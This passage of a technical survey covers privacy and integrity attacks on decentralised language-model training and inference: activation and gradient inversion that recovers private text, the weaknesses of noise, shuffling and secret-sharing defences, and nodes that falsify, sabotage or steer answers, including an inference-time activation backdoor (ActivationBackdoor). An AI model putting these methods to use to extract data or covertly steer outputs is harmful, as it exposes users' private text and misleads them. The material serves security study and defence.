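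### Decoding the activations of a private training run

Dai and colleagues used this similarity in what they call an activation inversion attack. It has three steps:

1. The attacker runs public text through the early layers of the public model, up to the point where the attacker's own stage begins, and records the activations.
2. The attacker trains a decoder on these pairs of text and activations. The decoder is a language model without the embedding table, so it takes activations as its input and produces text.
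3. The attacker feeds the decoder the activations that arrive during the private fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on GPT2-XL (48 layers), Bloom-7B1 (30 layers) and LLaMA3-8B (32 layers). They divided each model into six stages and put the attacker at the third. If the stages were equal, the activations reaching the attacker had passed through 16 layers of GPT2-XL and about 10 of the other two. They trained the 12-layer decoder on Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned each victim model for five passes over the private data, overfitting it so that its activations would differ as much as possible from the attacker's examples.

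On three general text collections, the decoder's output scored between 88 and 98 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words two texts share. On a set of invented personal records, it scored between 80 and 84. The table shows how often the attack recovered a detail exactly, ignoring spaces and special characters.

| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100% | 99% | 95% |
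| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Postal address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| 32-digit identifier | 17% | 4% | 10% |

Long random strings were the hardest to recover, but the decoder typically got more than 80% of their characters right. Dai and colleagues also tried to extract the records by prompting the fine-tuned models. The better of two methods recovered 18% of email addresses from Bloom and none from LLaMA3. A node that takes part in the training can therefore recover much more of the training data than someone who only uses the finished model.

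These figures may understate the risk because the decoder, unlike the best attacks on prompts, never checks its output against the recorded activations. For an attacker near the start of the chain, where fine-tuning barely changes the activations, such a check would probably correct many of the wrong digits, though Dai and colleagues did not test this.

They found that the decoder has to share the victim's architecture. With a decoder based on a different model, the output for Bloom and LLaMA3 was close to useless. This hardly hinders an attacker, who can see the architecture in the node's own layers. The need for a public starting model limits the attack more. All the experiments involved fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch has no public version to imitate, so the attacker would have to collect weights from the other stages.

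### Why a weight gradient contains the input

In federated learning, participants keep their private text on their own computers but send out weight gradients. A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and the gradient for those weights is computed directly from that input.

Suppose such a layer receives the input (2, −1, 3) and produces two outputs. On the way back, the gradients for the two outputs are 0.5 and −2. The gradient for each weight is the input number that the weight multiplies, times the gradient of the output it feeds:

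| | Output 1 (gradient 0.5) | Output 2 (gradient −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Input −1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 1.5 | −6 |

Each column is a multiple of the input. Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each output. Here the gradient of the first bias is 0.5, and dividing the first column by 0.5 gives the exact input, (2, −1, 3). *SSGD* (2020) gives the same derivation for a single neuron, following earlier work by Phong and colleagues.

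With more than one token, the layer adds up their contributions. Suppose a second token has the input (1, 0, 1) and output gradients of 1 and 1. The columns become (2, −0.5, 2.5) and (−3, 2, −5), and neither is still a multiple of an input. But in both inputs the first number is the sum of the other two, and the same is true of both columns. An attacker who finds this pattern in the columns can test every token in the vocabulary against it. A token with the embedding (1, 0, 1) passes, while one with (1, 2, 0) fails.

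A third token would generally destroy the pattern, because three independent inputs can be combined to give any three numbers. The test therefore works only when the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers. An embedding has three numbers in this example and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### From approximate images to exact text

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can recover training data from gradients, which the paper says people had long believed were safe to share. The attack starts from random data, computes the gradient that this data would produce, and adjusts the data until its gradient matches the real one. It recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) noted that the optimisation often failed to settle on an answer or found the wrong labels, and showed that for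 ordinary classifiers an attacker can read the correct label directly from the gradient.

Text proved harder to recover than images because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually. A 2022 attack called LAMP addressed this by using a language model to favour fluent guesses. On GPT-2, it scored 73 on ROUGE-1 when the gradient came from a single short sentence, but 9 when it came from eight.

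*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) scores 100 in both cases by replacing the optimisation with the test described above. It first applies the test to the gradient of the first attention layer to find the tokens in the batch. It then assembles sentences from left to right by extending each partial sentence with each token found, running the result through the first layer and testing the output against the gradient of the second. Causal attention makes this left-to-right search possible, as it does in the search for prompts.

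The results match the limit set by embedding size. On GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, recovery was nearly perfect for 32 sentences from film reviews but failed almost completely at 64, with a ROUGE-1 score of 3. On Llama 2, scores stayed above 97 for 128 sentences. Larger models usually have wider embeddings, so this attack recovers more from them.

### Larger batches, more local steps and compressed updates

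Newer attacks have weakened the protection that large batches were supposed to give individual texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, then searches for the small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. With 16 long film reviews in a batch, it scored 76 on ROUGE, compared with 32 for Petrov and colleagues' method. For images, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovered 94% to 100% of batches of up to 128 pictures just by observing an honest training step.

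Most of these attacks assume a central server that sees each participant's gradient separately. In a swarm, an ordinary node may see only the average. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that the average can be enough. If *c* participants report gradients with average *G*, and the attacker's own gradient is *g*, the average for everyone else is

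*R* = (*cG* − *g*) / (*c* − 1).

The attacker identifies likely tokens from *R*, builds candidate sentences and keeps those whose gradients appear in *R* at a consistent strength. It then subtracts their gradients, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the process until it finds no new ones.

In one test, four participants each contributed 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens, for a total of up to 2,048 tokens. This was well past the older test's limit for a model with 768-number embeddings. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and later passes brought the total to 100. With 512 sentences, recovery fell to 41–43%, and it made little difference whether the extra sentences came from more participants or larger batches.

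This attack has only been fully effective on models that run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version for models that run them one after the other, as most do, was less precise. The attack was also less reliable on long sentences, and at up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. Shrikanth and colleagues report that the older attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests, even with small batches. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Li's near-perfect scores for Petrov and colleagues' method on GPT-J, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

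Nodes often take several training steps before sharing an update, which saves bandwidth but did little to prevent recovery when Petrov and colleagues tested it. They trained a GPT-2 participant on the same 16 sentences 20 times, four at a time, and had it share only the total change in its weights after 80 steps. The recovered text still had a ROUGE-1 score of 96. The weights barely move when the steps are small, so the total change resembles one large gradient. In a shorter run of 10 passes, making the steps five times larger reduced the score from 95 to 84. A node that processes new text at every step would be better protected, because the number of tokens behind each update would soon exceed the limit for recovery.

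The effect of compressing gradients depends on both the compression and the attack. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) rounded the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to BF16, a common two-byte format. The 2024 method then recovered nothing, because rounding disrupted its pass-or-fail test. Their new method looks for embeddings that come close to satisfying the test across many layers, and its ROUGE-1 score fell only from 99 to 94.5. In 2024, Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 with 16-bit Llama models, so the older method's failure may depend on the number format or on how strictly the attacker sets the test.

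Sharing only the gradients of small adapters also compresses an update, but Petrov and colleagues' attack still scored 94 to 95 on Llama 2 with fairly large adapters. Stronger compression may work better. Zhu and colleagues found in 2019 that discarding part of the gradient was the most effective defence that left the training settings unchanged. But Dai and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Wu and colleagues that adapted to compressed gradients and recovered the text.

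### What a returned gradient gives away

A middle stage in a pipeline cannot easily use these gradient attacks. As Dai and colleagues point out, they require the whole model and its gradients, while the node has only its own part. The node computes its weight gradients from activations it has already received. But the activation gradients returned by the next stage are new information, because they depend on the private loss.

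Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, found that these gradients can undo a defence. In their system, a trusted computer holds the data and both ends of the model, and an untrusted one runs some of the middle layers. The trusted computer disguises its activations and mixes 32 real rows with 48 decoys before sending them. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 32 rows from 80, so guessing the right set is infeasible.

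The loss ignores the decoys, so its gradient with respect to them is exactly zero. The untrusted computer only has to look for these zeros to tell the decoys from the real rows. In each of nine training runs, this check identified the real rows in all 4,096 batches examined.

This did not reveal the text, because the rows remained disguised. An attack on their contents correctly identified only about one more token per hundred than always guessing the most common token, which was right 5% to 6% of the time. But the decoys had become useless, since an attacker with a better way of reading the rows would know which ones to read.

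The original privacy test missed the leak because it covered only the activations sent out. Politis and Pappas repeated the experiment with settings that preserved more of the model's quality. All six runs with unprotected gradients passed the original test but failed when the attacker could combine the activations with the returned gradients. Limiting the size of each row's gradient and adding noise hid the zeros with almost no loss of quality.

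The case is narrow. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, the untrusted computer trained a tiny substitute for the middle layers instead of running them, and Politis and Pappas did not measure attacks that combine observations from many training steps. But the zeros occur because the loss ignores the decoys, so a larger model would produce them too if its loss ignored the decoys completely.

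## Hiding inputs from the nodes that process them

A client can try to hide a prompt by altering the activations before sending them, splitting them among several nodes, or encrypting them. Altering them takes little computation, but attacks have defeated most of the methods tried so far. Splitting them works only if the nodes do not share the parts they receive, and full encryption is still far too slow for a large model.

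### Running the first layers locally

The client can run the first few layers itself and send only the resulting activations. A node then cannot look up embeddings in the public table, but its owner can still search for text that produces the same activations.

*What Does the Server See?* tested this arrangement with the first five layers on the client's machine. Its attack, ActInv, adjusts the embeddings for all positions at once until the resulting activations match those the server received, then takes the nearest token at each position. It recovered more than 98% of the tokens on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and 92% on the smallest Falcon3 model. The server also ran the last layer and picked each new token, so it could read the model's response without any attack.

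ActInv does not constrain the embeddings to stay close to real tokens, which Qu and colleagues had found important. The constraint probably mattered more in their attack because it had to work back through 60 layers, while ActInv had to work back through only five.

Keeping more layers on the client helps a little. In one test where the client also set half the numbers in each activation to zero, ActInv recovered 99% of the tokens when the client kept two layers and 70% when it kept seven, a quarter of the model's layers. The accuracy of a token-by-token search would probably fall much less, because it only runs candidates forward through the layers.

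The main drawback is the memory the client needs. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, five layers take about 9 GB at two bytes per parameter. A client that can hold most of the model has little need for a swarm.

### Noise and rounding

Another option that takes little computation is to add small random numbers to the activations before sending them. Qu and colleagues tested this on Llama-65B, with every participant adding noise. At a noise level of 0.1, their attack recovered 87.7% of tokens, compared with 88.4% without noise. At a level of 1, it recovered 79.5%, but the model wrote much worse text. Perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text, rose from 4.8 to 14.2.

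Noise protects so little because the attacker only has to choose from a limited set of candidates. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers, the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and the activations for the right candidate and a wrong one are a distance of 1 apart. The noise moves the activation by about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, more than six times that distance. But almost all of this movement is in directions unrelated to the difference between the two candidates. The attacker picks the wrong one only if the noise moves the activation more than 0.5 towards it, which is five standard deviations and happens about once in 3.5 million tries. The model has no list of candidates to help it remove the noise, so the noise carries through the remaining layers.

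Noise can ruin the answer before it hides the prompt. In *What Does the Server See?*, the strongest noise lowered GPT-4o's rating of Falcon3-1B's answers to general questions from 2.47 to 0.53 out of 4, while the ActInv attack still recovered 68% of the prompt. On Qwen3-0.6B, the same noise hid nearly all of the prompt but made the answers just as bad.

Rounding the activations also removes detail that an attacker could use. Qu and colleagues measured the effect on airline reviews:

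| Activations sent | Token accuracy | Names recovered in full | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rounding | 88.4% | 66.1% | 4.8 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 78.9% | 50.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 28.9% | 0.6% | 28.3 |

Four-bit rounding hid almost every name but also badly damaged the text. Petals normally sends about one byte per number, so the damage at eight bits may come from the particular rounding method.

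Clients can also change words before the model processes them. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) randomly replaces eligible words with similar ones, each with probability 1/(1 + *e*^ε), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At the default ε = 4, only about 1.8% of eligible words change. The paper recommends this method as a supplement to software that detects sensitive details, which makes sense because the method alone would leave nearly all the text readable to a node.

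*What Does the Server See?* proposes a more selective defence called PriPert. Changes of the same size to an activation can have very different effects on the input an attacker reconstructs. PriPert estimates which numbers in the activation affect the reconstruction most, and uses the estimate to choose which to set to zero. With half the numbers removed on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, ActInv recovered 41% of the tokens in general questions, compared with 96% when the client removed the smallest numbers instead. The model's answers scored 2.73 out of 4 for accuracy and completeness, down from 3.75 when PriPert removed a tenth of the numbers. PriPert took the client 4.4 seconds of processing per 1,000 tokens, about four times as long as adding noise.

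These results probably overstate the protection, because the numbers that PriPert keeps are exact. An activation in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 4,096 numbers, so removing half leaves 2,048, and the attacker can see which ones are missing. A token-by-token search that compared only the remaining numbers should still find the right token. The tests of PriPert covered ActInv and the attacks by Luo and colleagues, Dong and colleagues and Qu and colleagues, but not this search. Setting numbers to zero changes both the direction and the length of an activation. ActInv ignores only the change in length, though *What Does the Server See?* considers it already adapted to the zeros for that reason.

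### Shuffling the numbers

Shuffling has an advantage over noise because it need not make the model less accurate. Many steps in a layer treat each number separately, so the order of the numbers makes no difference. For example, one such step replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns (3, −5, 6, 1) into (3, 0, 6, 1). A client can send the shuffled list (6, 1, 3, −5), receive (6, 1, 3, 0) and restore the original order. For a list of 4,096 numbers, the number of possible orders is about 13,000 digits long. Designers of shuffling schemes argued that nobody could guess the right order.

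*PermLLM* (2024) uses shuffling for the steps that are slowest to compute under cryptographic protection, and generates a token every 3 seconds with the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM. The paper acknowledges that the scheme's security depends on a non-standard assumption about random shuffling. STIP, also from 2024, shuffles the model's weights to match the shuffled input, so a server can run the whole model on shuffled numbers. Centaur combines the two ideas.

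Thomas and colleagues broke all three schemes without guessing the order. Their search sorts the numbers in the recorded activation and in the activation each candidate token would produce, then compares the sorted lists. Some schemes also shuffle the activations for different tokens, but with causal attention, each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The search can therefore find the activation that depends only on the first token, then the one that depends on the first two, and so on. With both kinds of shuffling, it still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of 1,000 prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer.

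The STIP and Centaur papers also made a statistical argument for security. On average, a shuffled activation is less correlated with the input than a single number computed from the input with random weights, and the papers assumed that nobody could recover the input from that number. Thomas and colleagues reply that weak correlation does not prevent recovery. A single number can easily hold enough information to identify a token. The argument also treats each token separately, while the search uses the links that attention creates between tokens.

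Combining shuffling with slight noise worked much better against this search. The table gives results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Recovery is the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much text two passages share in the same order. A score of 1 means a perfect copy.

| Change | Recovery without shuffling | Recovery with both kinds of shuffling | Benchmark score, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
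| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 on the embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
| Noise of 0.1 on the embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| A random embedding before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| Model weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

The scores just above 100% are within random variation. Sorting discards the position of each number, which probably leaves so little difference between candidates that slight noise can hide it. Thomas and colleagues describe the combination as a potential solution, but warn that a better attack might defeat it. They also had no successful attack on schemes that can move any number to any position in the whole prompt's activations.

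More recent evidence gives little reason to trust shuffling. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) broke KV-Cloak, a scheme that disguises stored keys and values partly by shuffling them in blocks. Sixteen distinct rows can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, but if 15 of the 16 are identical, there are only 16 distinguishable orders. The attack uses repeated tokens to make rows identical in this way and work out how to undo the disguise. On eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, it recovered every token, though not their order. The reconstructed text was close to the original in meaning, and the attack identified sensitive values correctly 97.5% of the time.

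### Dividing the tokens among nodes

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, in *Cascade*, give each node only some of the tokens. Most of the work in a layer treats each token separately, so several nodes can share it easily. Attention is the exception, because it compares a "query" from each token with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of their values to use. Cascade handles a layer in three steps:

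1. Each main node holds the activations for its own tokens and computes their queries, keys and values.
2. A second group of nodes does the attention. Each one receives the queries for one set of tokens and the keys and values for another, and computes a partial result.
3. The main nodes combine the partial results for their tokens and finish the layer.

Each partial result comes with a total weight. If the totals are 3 and 1, the main node adds three quarters of the first result to one quarter of the second. This gives the same output as ordinary attention, so the model's answers stay the same.

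The missing tokens make the token-by-token search harder. If a node has the activation for token 2 and then nothing until token 7, its owner has to guess five tokens together. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, there are up to 10²⁷ combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take tens of billions of years. An attacker can shorten the search by trying likely text first. With 100 plausible tokens per position, there are only 10 billion combinations. But the stronger settings leave much longer gaps. With eight main nodes that each take eight tokens in a row, each node is missing 56 tokens between one group and the next.

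Thomas and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the missing tokens from first-layer activations. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.70 when four nodes took single tokens in turn and 0.22 when eight nodes took eight tokens at a time. Nodes that compute attention handle tokens from two groups, so Cascade divides their data more finely.

Longer runs of tokens make the gaps harder to fill, but they also expose more readable text. At the start of the model, each main node has the embeddings for its own tokens and can look up which tokens they represent. Eight consecutive tokens may contain a full name or a phone number, and this kind of leak is possible even when scores for reconstructing the whole prompt are low.

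Cascade also depends on the nodes not sharing what they see. If the main nodes pool their activations, they have the whole prompt and the original attack works again. If 5% of the nodes in a swarm are malicious, a random group of 18 machines (the number used in the larger speed test) has a 23% chance of including at least two of them. Two colluding nodes might not recover the whole prompt, but the gaps between their tokens would often be shorter.

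Thomas and colleagues measured the speed on BERT-Large, a small language model from 2018, with a 128-token input. Puma and MPCFormer are cryptographic systems.

| System | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.27 seconds | |
| Cascade, eight main nodes | 1.58 seconds | 0.2 GB |
| Puma | 73.7 seconds | 27.2 GB |
| MPCFormer | 141.2 seconds | 32.6 GB |

Cascade is much faster than the cryptographic systems, but its traffic is heavy for a home connection. It sends about 1.6 MB per token, roughly 20 times as much as Petals sends for a model 200 times larger. Each main node must also store the weights of every layer it works on, so eight nodes store eight copies. The designers offer no proof of security, only evidence from attacks they devised or adapted themselves.

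### Secret sharing between servers

Secret sharing can hide an input completely from any one server. The client splits each number into two random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. Suppose the secret number is 12 and arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 105 becomes 5. The client picks a random number, say 82, as one share. The other share must be 30, because 82 + 30 = 112, which becomes 12. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the secret is.

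The servers can still compute with the shares. To multiply the secret by a weight of 3, one server computes 3 × 82 = 246, which becomes 46, and the other computes 3 × 30 = 90. They return these results to the client, which adds them to get 136. This becomes 36, the correct answer to 3 × 12. Multiplying by a table of public weights consists entirely of steps like this, so each server can do its part alone.

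Other parts of a layer are harder. For example, neither server can tell from its share whether the secret number is negative, so the servers must exchange messages even to replace negative numbers with zero. Pal, in *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models*, cites an earlier system in which softmax, the step that sets the attention weights, used about 15 times as much communication as the matrix multiplications. GeLU, a function applied to each number separately, used about four times as much as the matrix multiplications.

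Later systems replaced these functions with simpler approximations. MPCFormer used rough ones that required retraining the model, Puma fitted different curves to different ranges of input, and NIMBUS adjusted the curves to the most common inputs. By Pal's estimate, this work made private inference about ten times faster in two years, but a 7-billion-parameter Llama still took about two minutes per token in early 2025.

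Protecting only the beginning of the model adds less overhead. *LLM-Redactor* used secret sharing only for the embedding lookup, which hides the tokens from each server at that step. But the remaining layers run on ordinary activations, so the attacks on activations still apply.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol for two servers. Either server may behave maliciously, but they must not collude. Neither learns anything about the client's queries, and the client can check the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, a leading private system from 2024 that does not check results. Each server does no more computation than in ordinary inference. A client needs 179 MB of local storage to use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared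 with 140 GB to run the model locally.

The low server overhead excludes the client's computation and the network traffic, and the client needs two servers instead of the usual one. Combining result checking with privacy protection may also save work. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) added a check to SIGMA and found it about 15 times faster than the best cryptographic proof for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, though with weaker guarantees.

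In an open swarm, a client cannot easily tell whether two servers are independent. If one attacker controls 5% of the nodes and the client picks two at random, the attacker gets both in one session out of 400, and can then add the shares together and read everything. That is much less often than with a single node, which would belong to the attacker in one session out of 20. An attacker with 20% of the nodes would get both in one session out of 25. Two organisations with separate owners and a reputation to lose would be a safer choice than two anonymous accounts.

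### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because it does not need a second server. The client encrypts the prompt with a key that nobody else has, the node computes directly on the encrypted numbers, and the client decrypts the result. Even if all the nodes collude, they learn little more than how much data the client sent and when.

As of April 2026, *LLM-Redactor* estimated that running a complete language model under fully homomorphic encryption was 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and considered it impractical for models large enough to chat. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 28 hours to 12 days. *LLM-Redactor* demonstrated the technique only on a small program that labels text as sensitive or not.

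Luo and colleagues report a time of 14 minutes per token for an encrypted protocol on a 7-billion-parameter Llama, about 840 times slower than ordinary inference. The ratio is smaller partly because the ordinary model was also slow, at an implied one second per token. Time per token better indicates whether anyone could use such a system. At 14 minutes per token, even a 100-token answer would take almost a day.

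### Hiding the sender

A client can also hide who sent a prompt without hiding what it says. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *PlanetServe*, designed a network that does this by passing requests through other users' computers. It works as follows:

1. The client sets up several paths, each through three other users. The last user on each path acts as a proxy for the client.
2. The client encrypts the prompt and splits both the encrypted text and its key into pieces. A set number of pieces is enough to restore them.
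3. Each piece travels along a different path to its proxy, which forwards it to the node that runs the model.
4. That node collects enough pieces to decrypt the prompt, runs the model and sends the answer back in pieces through the same proxies.

The node learns the proxies' addresses but not the client's. To decrypt a prompt in transit, an attacker would need to control users on enough of the paths and work out which pieces belong together. Suppose there are four paths, any three pieces are enough, and one attacker controls 5% of users. The attacker would then have a user on at least three paths for about 1% of prompts. Because one piece is spare, the message still arrives if one path fails. Slow public-key encryption is needed only to set up the paths, so each message takes little computation.

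But the node that runs the model reads the whole prompt. Fang and colleagues suggest trusted hardware for sensitive requests, which would hide the prompt from the node's owner. Without it, anonymity protects general questions better than personal ones, because a medical letter may name the patient and a series of prompts may make the writer easy to recognise. PlanetServe also assumes that each node runs a complete model. In a system like Petals, every new token would have to travel the longer route to and from the client, slowing the answer.

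### Private swarms

Qu and colleagues, like the developers of Petals, advise using only trusted participants for confidential prompts. A private swarm hides nothing from its members, but the client has reason to believe they will not try to recover the prompt. This approach loses no accuracy and adds no computation, so a hospital or university with several graphics cards can use the same software at normal speed.

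The main difficulty is finding enough trusted hardware. Qu and colleagues estimate that Llama-65B needs six participants with 24 GB cards. The swarm also has to keep strangers out and encrypt its traffic, and an outsider who hacked a single machine could see the same data as a curious member.

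## How a node can falsify an answer

A node can return wrong numbers even when the numbers it receives are disguised to hide the prompt. What it returns depends on its owner's goal. A free-rider wants to be paid for work the node did not do, a saboteur wants answers to fail or never arrive, and a manipulator wants the client to receive particular content, such as a false claim or a product recommendation.

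Borzunov and colleagues expected manipulation in Petals from the start, but they expected free-riding only if the network began to reward node owners, for example with points to spend on faster service. Without rewards, an owner who wants to save electricity can just disconnect.

### Doing less work than promised

The most obvious fraud is to run a smaller model than the user paid for. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who pays for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and gets answers from Llama 2 with 7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model needs 140 GB of memory and the smaller one 14 GB, which fits on a single good gaming card. The smaller model also needs about a tenth of the arithmetic for each token.

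At BeeNet's prices, cutting a reasonably busy card's electricity use by 90% would save about 1.7 cents per million output tokens, or 30% of the payment. An owner whose card cannot hold the requested model gains much more by cheating, because they could not earn anything from that model honestly. Lin and Zhang cover this case by assuming that a cheat gains the full payment for the job.

*VeriLLM* (2025) lists other ways to save work. A node can compress the model, stop early, or send stored or invented activations instead of computing new ones. Stopping early makes the most sense when the client pays a fixed price per request, since a node paid by the token earns less for a short answer. Reusing stored activations falsifies the answer only if the input is different.

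Compression is fraud only if the client did not agree to it. Petals nodes compress their layers openly, and the loss of quality is often small, as it was for the four-bit model that Thomas and colleagues tested. Before each job starts, Lin and Zhang's market therefore records exactly what a node has promised, including a code that identifies the model's weights, the software version and the settings.

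Clients can't reliably detect a substituted model from the text of its answers. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish the answers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from those of six smaller models. On 10,000 new prompts, it rejected 36.1% of the genuine answers and accepted 58.9% of the substitutes. This is barely better than accepting 60% of all answers at random, which would reject 40% of the genuine ones and accept 60% of the substitutes. At these rates, a client would need roughly 1,500 answers to tell an honest node from one that always cheats. A stronger classifier might need fewer, since this one was based on BERT, a small model from 2018. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also says that judging a model by its output is unreliable, even when the responses are good.

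A node can also cheat selectively. Sun and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can recognise questions from well-known benchmarks, run the right model for those, and use a cheaper one for everything else. If a client asks for activations as evidence, the provider may be able to send stored activations from the right model that are unrelated to the prompt.

### How a change at one stage reaches the answer

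A node that holds only one stage never writes any text. It can still change the answer by changing the activations it sends.

Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, and that the model is choosing between "yes" and "no". The output layer multiplies the activation by a pair of weights for each word and adds up the results. The weights are (2, 0) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". A malicious node should send (1.0, 0.5) but sends (0.6, 0.9) instead:

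| Activation sent | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5), correct | 2 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 1 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | "yes" |
| (0.6, 0.9), false | 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.9 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5 | "no" |

If the client picks words at random according to their probabilities, the change lowers the chance of "yes" from 62% to 43%, under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. An honest chain could also have produced "no", so a single wrong answer doesn't prove that a node cheated.

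Honest nodes later in the chain do not correct the error, because each one runs its layers on the activations it receives and has no copy of the correct ones. Suppose an honest stage after the attacker multiplies every number by 1.5. With the correct activation, it would produce (1.5, 0.75), and "yes" would win by 3.0 to 2.25. It receives the false activation instead and produces (0.9, 1.35), so "no" wins by 2.25 to 1.8. The honest node's computation is correct, but it increases the false lead from 0.3 to 0.45.

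Real layers amplify some changes and shrink others. Let δ be a small change to the activations leaving stage *s*, and let *J*ᵣ be the table of derivatives that describes how the output of stage *r* responds to its input. After the last stage, *K*, the change is approximately

*J*ₖ · … · *J*ₛ₊₁ · δ.

Two changes of the same size can have very different effects, depending on which numbers they raise and lower. Since an open model's weights are public, an attacker can work out in advance how a change will affect the later layers' output.

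Changes made while the model reads the prompt last the longest. If a node sends false activations for the prompt, later stages compute false keys and values, store them and reuse them for every token of the answer. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the activations exchanged at this point influence every token the model generates. The answer would still be affected even if the malicious node processed all of it honestly from then on.

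Petals' recovery from a lost connection would not remove the error. If the malicious node leaves, its replacement gets the correct inputs, but the later nodes still hold the false keys and values. If a later node leaves, the client sends its replacement the same false activations, and the replacement computes the same false keys and values. To remove the error, the client would have to restart the session with a different node in the attacker's place.

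The last node in the chain has no later stages to affect, and the client's output layer processes each token separately. To keep influencing the answer directly, that node must keep altering the activations it sends for new tokens, or alter the keys and values in its own memory. But a single false token can also affect the rest of the answer. Once the client has picked "no", that word goes back through the chain as part of the text, and the model tends to continue with reasons for "no".

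### Ruining answers and steering them

A node's owner who does not mind being noticed can sabotage a session with little skill, by sending random numbers or replying so slowly that the session becomes useless. A more careful saboteur makes the failure hard to trace. Shi and colleagues cut the success rate of three recent open models from between 71% and 98% to an average of 3%, using changes no larger than the normal differences between honest machines. The changes worked mostly by ending answers almost immediately. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

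Manipulation is harder, because the answer has to stay fluent enough for the client to believe it. The main technique is activation steering, which adds a set of numbers associated with some trait to a model's activations as it runs. It has legitimate uses, such as making a model more truthful, but in 2023 researchers showed that it also works as an attack. They used it to change how models trained to follow instructions behaved on four tests of alignment, meaning how well a model acts as people intend. The attack needed little or no extra computation.

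*Steering in the Shadows* describes a later version that concentrates a limited amount of steering on the most sensitive layers and tokens. It shifted several open models strongly towards malice, false statements, flattery or a chosen sentiment, while their answers stayed coherent and they kept their general abilities. This attacker could choose among the model's layers, but a node in a swarm can alter only what passes through its own stage, so it may have less effect if the most sensitive layers are elsewhere.

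ActivationBackdoor, which Su, Zhang and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, applies steering to models split between several participants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Backdoors are usually trained into a model's weights, but here the attacker alters activations during inference, and only when the trigger is present. Anyone who downloaded and inspected the public model would therefore find nothing wrong with it, and test prompts would get unaltered answers unless they contained the trigger.

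According to Shi and colleagues, ActivationBackdoor is not explicitly designed to keep its changes small. Its designers tested it mainly against a defence that looks for statistically unusual activations, not one that checks whether the node computed its layers correctly. A large change should be easy to catch by rerunning the stage, but only if the verifier reruns a request that contains the trigger. Shi and colleagues cite *Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes*, a July 2026 study by Cihangiroglu and Nocera, among earlier efforts to trace errors to the node responsible.

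### One stage compared with a whole model

The owner of a node that serves a whole model needs none of these techniques, because the node handles text and the owner can rewrite the answer. The owner could also add hidden instructions to the prompt so that the correct model produces a fluent but slanted response.

| Aim | Node with one stage | Node with the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Save work | Compress its layers, skip some, or resend old activations | Run any smaller model, stop early, or resend an old answer |
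| Ruin answers | Send activations that later layers cannot use | Send nonsense, or nothing |
| Steer answers | Find activations that the later layers will turn into the wanted content | Edit the answer or the prompt directly |
| Target particular prompts | Recognise them from the activations | Read them |

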